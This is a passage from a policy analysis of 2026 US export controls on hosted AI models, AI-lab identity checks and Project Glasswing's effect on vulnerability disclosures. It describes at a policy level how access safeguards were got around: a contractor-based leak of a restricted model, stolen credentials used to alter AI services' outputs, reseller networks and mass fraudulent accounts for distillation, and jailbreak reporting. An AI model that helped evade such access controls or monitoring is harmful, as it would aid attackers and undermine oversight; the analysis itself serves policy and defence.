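Politics also made the order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Outsiders could not tell whether the order was retaliation, because the letter was private and the evidence was unpublished.

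At a House hearing in July, Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call", but he wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He also said that BIS had not sent the order to other agencies for review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send an "is informed" letter.

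### Is a prompt an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, access to the running model, and its answers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

Weights fit export law best because they are technology that someone can take away. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be best placed to fix a security problem.

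Access fits the export rules much less well. BIS said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access isn't a release because it reveals nothing. Someone who asks Claude a question sees the answer but not the weights or source code.

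The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability with enough answers, selling access may gradually transfer the technology. But the regulations already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison with object code would be somewhat weaker if distillation proved much easier than reverse engineering.

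The third theory treats dangerous answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the rule on intrusion tools already covers technology for developing intrusion software. An answer that teaches a foreign government to build such software might therefore be a controlled export under existing law. This is the government's most promising argument for coding agents, but it supports a ban on certain answers to certain people, not the requirement that a Canadian lawyer get a licence to summarise a contract.

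The provisions Lutnick cited were also narrower than his order. One lets BIS restrict exports that risk ending up with military intelligence services in specified countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about that risk, but it considers a worldwide licence requirement for every foreigner unprecedented. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Lutnick had first followed the public notice and interagency process they believed the law required.

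In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology. The House seemed to think BIS lacked this power, since there would otherwise be little need for the bill.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes Legion's arguments. The company invoked the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. It also argued that a law protecting the free exchange of "informational materials" prevented the government from relying on its emergency economic powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.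 An order limited to foreign military users, or to employees with access to weights, would have had a stronger legal basis than the one he sent.

### Government review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to create a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order ruled out a mandatory licence. Agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities.

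The June letter made this voluntary system look less voluntary, because a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best product may find it hard to refuse a test. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process.

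OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seems to have gone through this process before it was ready. Mayer Brown describes a developer, almost certainly OpenAI, that previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners on 26 June. The developer told the government which partners were taking part and called the arrangement a short-term step. Axios reported that OpenAI considered such reviews unsustainable.

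To get its models back, Anthropic promised the government more early access, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. If the two sides had had an agreed scale in June, they could have argued about the technique's score instead of whether Fable 5 was a cyber weapon.

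### New rules on remote access

The bills that followed were mostly about computing power. On 26 June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act was still pending at the end of June. In August, two senators introduced four more bills, which IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes as an effort to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage.

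BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. On 19 November, it began requiring a licence for advanced AI chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

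The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works with, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

BIS therefore controls remote access by controlling where the chips may go, so the rule still centres on physical export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's old position on cloud services. BIS also removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. None of this requires a licence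 for an ordinary foreign customer to send prompts to a coding agent.

### Anthropic's own ownership rule

Private companies had already started to screen customers in a similar way. Anthropic sells only in countries on its own list, which excludes China. In September 2025, it also barred organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal pressure to share data with their governments or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use subsidiaries abroad to get around its regional restrictions.

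Anthropic's rule is broader than most restricted-party screening because it covers a whole country's companies instead of named offenders. A Chinese-owned game studio in Berlin loses access even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. But the rule's 50% ownership threshold is easier to avoid than the 25% threshold US banks use to identify a customer's owners. If two Chinese investors each owned 30% of a company, a bank would identify both, but Anthropic would bar the company only if it adds their shares together.

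The rule is harder to enforce than to write. Anthropic apparently doesn't ask organisations who owns them when it checks their identity. It can look up some owners in public registers, but a buyer who uses a shell company in a country that keeps ownership records secret may still pass. As a private company, Anthropic doesn't need to prove that access is an export before it refuses a customer. But the studio in Berlin has no licence to apply for, and probably no court would order Anthropic to serve it.

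### What a hosted model changes

The questions exporters ask apply fairly well to a hosted coding agent. An AI company can check where a customer is, who owns it, whether it is on a government list and what it wants to do. It can also vary access by type of customer, as ACE does, so that a foreign bank gets defensive tools that a foreign military doesn't. Trusted-access programmes already work a little like licences, and the US government helps review applicants for the highest tier of Anthropic's programme.

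A machine is hard to recall once it has shipped, but Anthropic, like a cloud provider, can cut off a customer in the middle of a task. This weakens the case for banning access in advance, since the company can give a customer it has doubts about limited access, monitor what they do, and withdraw access later. A ban still has some justification, because an exploit that the customer has already copied is as hard to recall as a machine.

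An export ban also does more damage to users of a hosted service than to owners of physical equipment. If the US stops exports of a machine tool, factories that already own one can keep using it. In June, customers suddenly lost a model that they had built into their work. Legion told the court that the loss threatened its survival.

AI models are also harder to classify than physical goods. An exporter can look up a machine tool by its specifications, which don't change after it leaves the factory. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards during the dispute. A control that names the model doesn't account for the safeguards, which determine what most users can get from it, but one that depends on the safeguards has to be reviewed whenever they change, which may be every few weeks.

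Finally, export law assumes separate transfers from one party to another, as Hoefer argues, while anyone can call a hosted model at any time. A company can apply for a licence to ship one machine to one buyer, but not for each of the hundreds of requests in a single coding session. Any workable licence would therefore have to cover an account, and the company would need to know who uses it.

### The case for state control

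The best reason to involve the state is that AI companies profit from the access they are supposed to limit. A government may also know more about foreign front companies, and it can apply one rule to every developer, so a customer Anthropic refuses can't go to a competitor. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. When it objected to the June order, it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

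Hoefer describes two tests for when a government should restrict a model. Under the first, it restricts a model only if that model adds significantly to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have the same ability. The first test avoids pointless bans but requires up-to-date knowledge of every rival model, including foreign ones. The second is easier to apply and lets a government act early, but it could cover nearly every advanced model. On Anthropic's evidence, the June order fails the first test, because Haiku 4.5 could do what alarmed the officials. It might pass the second, because Fable 5 had Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards.

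Rasser, a national security analyst, wants Congress to create an independent review agency with a range of responses. A narrow jailbreak might lead to a patch and extra monitoring, while only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a written decision, which companies could challenge in court. This process would have worked well for the Amazon report, because 72 hours is long enough to run the same prompts on other models. The agency would also cost money, and Rasser estimates that CAISI, the obvious body to build on, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

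### The objection from allied countries

Lutnick's order applied equally to a hospital in Norway and a military hacker in Russia. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) emphasise in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a country which relies on American models now needs Washington's permission to use them. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, reached the same conclusion for India within two days of the order.

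The legal scholar Théodore Christakis (2026) partly disagrees, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans shouldn't read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether or not it was a proportionate response to a security concern. Americans lost access too, which supports his view. But the partial release on 26 June went to American organisations first, so an allied power company had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than an American one. Allies now know that they can be harmed even if nobody intends it.

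Smaller countries can't easily protect themselves by building their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced models, and that the cost of training one at least doubles every year. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers where they can, pool resources with neighbours, and keep open-weight models in reserve. They caution that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins.

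Strict controls may also drive customers to other suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that buyers who fear losing American technology will accept a worse product they can rely on, and that other countries will develop one for them. Rasser makes a similar point about Chinese models, which are cheaper and close behind. In trying to keep coding agents away from Chinese intelligence, the US government could therefore lead more of its allies to use Chinese agents. An advance promise to approved allied users, with a fixed notice period and a right of appeal, would reduce that risk, and the government could still cut off a user it has good evidence against.

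## How well do identity checks keep attackers out?

In the best documented leaks, intruders avoided identity checks by using a contractor's access, a customer's stolen credentials, or accounts that somebody else had opened. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many malicious applicants its checks turn away. The evidence therefore comes mainly from cases that became public and from a large experiment in the sale of shell companies, an older industry with KYC rules.

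### Access through a contractor or a stolen credential

A small group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it for selected partners. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they belonged to a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. One of them reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group combined this person's access with details of Anthropic's practices from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company, and guessed where the model was. The group still had access when Bloomberg revealed the leak two weeks later, and proved it with a live demonstration.

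No one in the group had applied for access, so they didn't have to deceive Anthropic's reviewers. The failure was in the contractor's systems, which apparently let someone who knew the right address use a model Anthropic hadn't meant them to have. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. It doesn't seem to have published the outcome of its investigation.

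The group may have done no damage. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that it used the model to build simple websites. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Bloomberg's story, adds that members avoided hacking partly because they didn't want to attract attention. This is second-hand, but it suggests that fear of monitoring restrained people whom vetting hadn't kept out. Attackers with the same access would have had far more time than they needed, since Mythos Preview could write a serious Linux exploit in half a day.

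David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If, for illustration, 5,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 39%. With 500 people it would be about 5%. Anthropic's later limits of 75 and 25 users per organisation therefore reduce a risk that passport checks cannot remove. Lindner also thought China already had the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had got in.

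Stolen credentials can give an attacker the same access without an insider's help. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the members of a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how they collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would produce and resold the access, with instructions for making prohibited content such as sexual images of celebrities. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) alleges that the group also relied on custom software. These are one side's claims in a civil case, and the content was unrelated to hacking, but a stolen credential would give access to a coding agent in the same way.

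When an attacker uses a stolen credential, a stricter check at sign-up would have made no difference, because everything the provider has on file about its customer is true but someone else is using the account. The short-lived keys and hardware keys that the labs now require in parts of their programmes make a stolen credential less useful. Monitoring can also help if the account's requests suddenly change.

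### What resale does to a check

A shadow API is an unofficial service that resells access to a model and hides the end user from the model's developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched for such services in the code that accompanies published research. They started with papers from two large conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 of them through a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those services' addresses. By December 2025 they had found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

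Most of these researchers worked in places such as China, where some American developers don't sell, so the audit can't be used to count attackers. But an attacker can buy from the same services, and the developer then learns little from KYC. It sees one customer, the reseller, and even if the reseller's name and documents are genuine, they don't identify the people writing the prompts. Monitoring is also harder because many people's requests arrive through one account. Banning the reseller cuts off harmless buyers along with the attacker, and the ban works only until the reseller opens another account.

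Investigators can't count on a reseller to know its customers, and may have trouble finding the reseller itself. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 reseller services, and only one service had a valid company registration.

Many buyers also didn't get the model they had paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (addresses to which a program sends its requests), covering eight models at each of three popular services. They fingerprinted each endpoint by sending it prepared questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and the answers from three more differed substantially from the official model's. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the three services.

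The most likely explanation is that a reseller can profit by charging for an expensive model and sending the request to a cheaper one. The buyer sees only text, and can hardly complain to the developer about a service that breaks the developer's terms. An anonymous seller also has little reputation to protect, and 4 of the 17 services had already closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. They are cautious about blaming sellers, however, because a fingerprint gives a probability rather than proof, it can't establish what the seller intended, and the results apply to only three of the 17 services.

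Substitution gives developers some accidental protection, because an attacker who pays for a strong coding model may receive a weak one. But 10 of the 24 endpoints showed neither problem, so attackers could probably buy genuine access too.

AI companies have bought resold access on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers, obtained through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic later made two accusations against the Chinese company Alibaba. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes the first, made in a letter to two senators,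 and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the figures from the second.

| Anthropic's accusation | Developers | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June 2026, covering 22 April to 5 June | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
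| September 2026, covering May to July | Alibaba | Over 3,500 at the daily peak | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, and all the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, described a similar problem to a congressional committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

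These totals are large, but each account did little to stand out. The campaign described in June involved 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days across 25,000 accounts, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. Even at the later peak of almost 3 million exchanges a day, accounts averaged under 860 each. A busy programmer's coding agent could match that, since a single task may take hundreds of calls. A limit on each account would therefore catch very little of this activity. Anthropic found the February campaigns by comparing accounts and noticing the same narrow kinds of prompt, identical traffic patterns and shared payment methods.

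Anthropic responded in February by strengthening verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because these were the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. The summer's totals were larger, but demand may have grown and Anthropic may have become better at detection, so the increase doesn't prove that the stronger checks failed. Resellers could clearly still get accounts in bulk, though.

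### The shell-company experiment

Some criminals pass identity checks with false papers. Internet Cases (2026) summarises a May 2026 US court ruling about a group that used forged government IDs and shell companies to get past identity checks for digital certificates. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the group carried on.

A shell company exists legally but does no real business. If nobody can trace its owner, an attacker can easily hide behind it, because it has a genuine name, address and registration number, which are the details Anthropic asks organisations to provide. International rules are supposed to prevent untraceable companies by requiring the firms that set them up to identify the real owner.

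In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms follow the rules by posing as 21 fictitious consultants and sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email asked for a company with as much confidentiality as possible, and most asked what identity documents the firm would need. The researchers varied the sender at random. In the baseline version, he came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In other versions, he either came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, or was a citizen of a country that people associate with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Because the versions were assigned at random, any systematic difference between the replies must come from the emails.

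Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no documents at all. The table covers the international part of the experiment, which included only a few American firms. The table's percentages are shares of all emails sent, including unanswered ones. It leaves out refusals and requests for weaker forms of ID.

| Type of email | Number sent | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified photo ID | No reply |
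|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Mention of legal penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offer of extra payment for secrecy | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

The rules intend firms to check riskier customers more strictly, but these firms were less likely to ask the two suspicious customers for certified ID than they were to ask the baseline customer. They also replied to the suspicious customers less often. The man who looked like a corrupt official was about as likely as the man from Norway to be offered an anonymous company. Firms were somewhat more careful with the possible terrorist, though 23 of 425 still offered him one.

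Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues), a related study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were significantly less compliant.

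Findley and colleagues summarise the results in a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers an untraceable company. The count was 12 in the international sample. If every approach independently has an 8.4% chance of success, a customer who emails 12 firms has a 65% chance of at least one offer, rising to 89% with 25 firms. The system can therefore fail even when most firms follow the rules, because a criminal needs only one that doesn't.

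A decade of stricter rules doesn't seem to have helped. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the first round, from 2010 and 2011, with a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021. Offers without ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the apparent decline in checking may not be real, but the results show no clear improvement. Public registers of company owners, a popular reform of the period, didn't require proof of identity, and the British register came to include an obviously false entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ" resident in Heaven.

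AI companies should be more consistent than shell-company sellers about asking for identification, because Anthropic and OpenAI each run one process for every applicant to a programme, while the sellers are thousands of small firms, many of them unregulated. The experiment stopped at the request for documents, so it didn't test how often a forged passport succeeds, which matters more for an AI company. The firms' indifference to risk is the more useful warning. A senior official of the body that sets the international rules complained that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "basic tick-box approach", and an AI company can do the same if its reviewers confirm that a document exists without asking whether the application makes sense.

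Encouragingly, the study also found that in several countries where these firms are licensed and regulated, they almost always asked the fictitious customers for identity documents.

### A worked example

Attackers are rare, which limits what even a good check can do. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access, 100 of them malicious, and a check stops 90% of the attackers but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, since no public data give the real ones. The check would reject 90 attackers and 4,995 legitimate applicants, and 10 attackers would still get access.

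The check rejects 90 attackers and 5% of 99,900 honest applicants, which is 4,995 people. It admits 10 attackers. The share of rejected applicants who are attackers is:

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants is an attacker, and an identity check rejects 90% of attackers and about 5% of honest applicants. More than 98 of every 100 people it rejects are honest, so a rejection is very weak evidence that someone is an attacker. The check is still useful, because it reduces the share of attackers from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 9,500 approved users.

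Now suppose the company monitors approved accounts, and over a month its system flags 80% of the remaining attackers and 0.1% of honest users.

| | Attackers | Honest people |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 100 | 99,900 |
| Rejected by the check | 90 | 4,995 |
| Approved | 10 | 94,905 |
| Flagged by monitoring | 8 | 95 |
| Approved and never flagged | 2 | 94,810 |

Monitoring reduces the attackers from ten to two and flags 103 accounts. About 1 in 13 of those accounts belongs to an attacker, compared with 1 in 57 of the applicants rejected by the identity check. A small team could read the records of all 103 before banning anyone. Monitoring is much more precise because it is based on what users do, while the identity check has to rely on documents and promises.

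Monitoring can also make up for a less strict check. Suppose the check stops 70% of attackers and wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants. It admits 30 of the 100 attackers, and the same monitoring catches 24 of them. That leaves six, fewer than the ten who get past the stricter check without monitoring. The number of honest applicants rejected also falls, from 4,995 to 999.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rates, and also on whether rejected attackers try again. If monitoring flagged 1% of honest users instead of 0.1%, the list would contain 949 honest users and the same eight attackers, and reviewers might well stop reading carefully. If the 90 rejected attackers each try once more with the same 10% chance, another nine get in, bringing the total from 10 to 19. Their chances on the second try may be better if they learned from the first rejection, or worse if they have only one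 forged passport.

The example also counts catching an attacker after three weeks as a success. That is reasonable for an attacker who needs months of access, such as a ransomware developer or a company copying the model. It is much less reasonable for one who wants a single exploit. A classifier is more likely to stop that attacker in time.

### Deterring, costing and identifying attackers

Defenders of identity checks can argue that the checks are useful despite these weaknesses. Checks can discourage some attackers from trying, make access more expensive for the rest, and leave records for investigators. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and much of it concerns bans, lawsuits and monitoring rather than identity checks.

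Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure because people who give up never appear in the records. The best figures concern email accounts. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes Storm-1152, a group that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale, some of which ransomware groups used. After Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023, sign-up traffic fell by about 60%, roughly the share of sign-ups that Microsoft and its partners had judged abusive. The relief lasted months, but the group later returned with a new site, and Microsoft went back to court in July 2024. The loss of the tools probably did more to stop the sign-ups than fear of punishment.

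In the lawsuit against Storm-2139, a group that sold stolen AI access, a court order let Microsoft seize one of the group's websites. Members then speculated about which of them Microsoft had identified, and some suspected members emailed its lawyers to blame others. Microsoft calls the legal action a powerful deterrent, and the emails suggest that some people were frightened. But others published the lawyers' personal details, and Microsoft doesn't report how many members stopped.

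Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains more hopeful evidence. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state hackers and ordinary criminals. Apart from one case of copying, none of them used a Fable or Mythos model. The restrictions on those models may have kept attackers away. But Fable is open to ordinary customers, so its classifiers may have been more effective than any identity check, and both model families were new for most of the period. Anthropic also selected notable cases from those it had detected. Attackers may have found the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models good enough.

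The resale market is some evidence that restrictions make access more expensive, since people wouldn't pay a middleman, or risk getting a fake model, if they could easily get the real one. But accounts without serious identity checks can be extremely cheap. Storm-1152 created 750 million accounts and earned "millions of dollars" from them. Even $10 million would be little more than one cent per account. A reseller who needs a different person's passport and face for each account must pay more than that, though it is unclear how much more. The extra cost would matter most to someone who needs thousands of accounts.

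The evidence is strongest for helping investigations, although the useful records weren't identity documents. Anthropic used request metadata to trace one set of accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and linked another to Moonshot because the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and found two more in the United States. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that the company was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in several countries.

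If the attackers had used their own accounts, a verified name would have given investigators a quicker start. When an account is stolen, the name on file is the victim's, but the victim can replace the key and help work out when it was taken. If the account belongs to a reseller, investigators have one real person or company to question, provided the documents were genuine and the reseller is in a country that will cooperate.

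## Whom do the gates help, and whom do they shut out?

Identity checks and approval processes also affect people who don't intend to attack anyone. Some benefit by getting a strong model months before attackers do, while others wait for approval or never qualify. The best measurement of this benefit comes from Project Glasswing, which gave a few large American companies early use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

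### What early access did for the chosen firms

In November 2026, Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, published a study of the programme based on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Most of these have a CVE catalogue record that lists the date, the affected product and often the finder's name. Mosk collected 176,384 records published between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 entries that appear only in China's national database.

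Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. None of the Chinese firms could have joined, because Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from all its models. He measured how much disclosures grew in each group from the six months before the launch to the six months after it, and treated the difference between the groups as the effect of access. He needed the comparison because public AI tools were improving too, so disclosures might have risen anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing.

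The rate has to be proportional, because a Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month before the launch and the average Chinese firm fewer than one. Mosk used the logarithm of one plus each firm's monthly count, and estimated an effect of 0.784. As a percentage, that is:

e^0.784 − 1 ≈ 1.19, or about 120%

The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The firms probably weren't just clearing out old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

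Glasswing firms also seem to have fixed flaws as quickly as before. Mosk looked at 658 flaws that outside researchers reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes findings to software vendors and records the dates. Glasswing firms did not become slower than other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the Zero Day Initiative publishes a flaw only after the vendor ships a fix, so a vendor with a growing pile of unfixed reports could still look fast.

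### How much of the rise came from Mythos?

Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms because so many people depend on their software, so they differ from the Chinese firms in more than their access to Mythos. Mosk checked for this in several ways. The two groups did not diverge significantly before the Glasswing firms got access, a test that pretended the launch came a year earlier found no effect, and leaving out any one firm made little difference. He also added nine Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too, but they had only 10 disclosed vulnerabilities between them, so the study can't show much about Russia.

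The logarithm could have exaggerated the result. Because of the added one, it barely reflects growth at firms that disclose almost nothing, which include most of the Chinese firms. But a second statistical method without this problem gave an even larger increase, to about three times the earlier level.

A comparison with 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, gave a much smaller increase of about 40%, and the usual margin of error includes zero. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Timing explains much of the difference, because disclosures compared with the Chinese firms were only about 27% higher in the first month of access and 68% higher in the second.

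Most of the growth therefore came from June onwards, when American firms could use more than Mythos Preview. OpenAI also had a programme for defenders, and Chinese firms could use neither company's models. The 120% may partly reflect access to American AI in general, and it may also reflect spending. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

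The best evidence that Mythos itself made a difference is the rise in vulnerabilities that firms found internally. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 of these a month before it had access and 32 afterwards. But internal finds account for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, although Mosk writes that researchers outside the Glasswing firms couldn't use the model. Some of those outsiders may have worked for another Glasswing firm, and others presumably used public models.

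A disclosure count also misses many flaws. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, that its partner Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In Mosk's data, Cloudflare published no vulnerabilities in April or May. Many of the bugs were probably in systems that Cloudflare runs itself, where no customer has to install a patch and there is little reason to publish. Mosk had also counted Cloudflare among the 26 firms without access, because Anthropic hadn't named most of its early partners. Such mistakes would make the effect of access look smaller than it was.

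### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, because it shows them where to look before everyone has installed the patch. Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share.

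That looks like a two-thirds drop in attacks, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Before the launch they disclosed about 340 flaws a month in total, so the share was:

6.5 ÷ 340 = 1.9%

If total disclosures rise by two thirds and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the share becomes:

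6.5 ÷ 567 = 1.1%

The share falls even though there are no fewer attacks. The result suggests that attackers weren't using most of the extra flaws, and that publishing them didn't cause a surge in new attacks. Attacks might still decrease later, because attackers had probably developed most of that summer's zero-days before the launch.

Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". Exploitation is rare, and attacks on Chinese products take much longer to come to light, a median of 175 days after publication. His figures rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms, but not a moderate rise or fall.

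The study also doesn't measure the effect of keeping Mythos from attackers. Attackers lacked it whether they targeted Microsoft's products or Huawei's, so comparing the two can't show that effect. Measuring it would require a similar period in which attackers had the model. Mosk's results are a reason to give defenders a head start, but they don't show how much damage attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

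### Thousands of findings, hundreds of patches

Anthropic's totals are much larger than Mosk's. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Software companies usually give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so most of these were still secret and outsiders couldn't check them.

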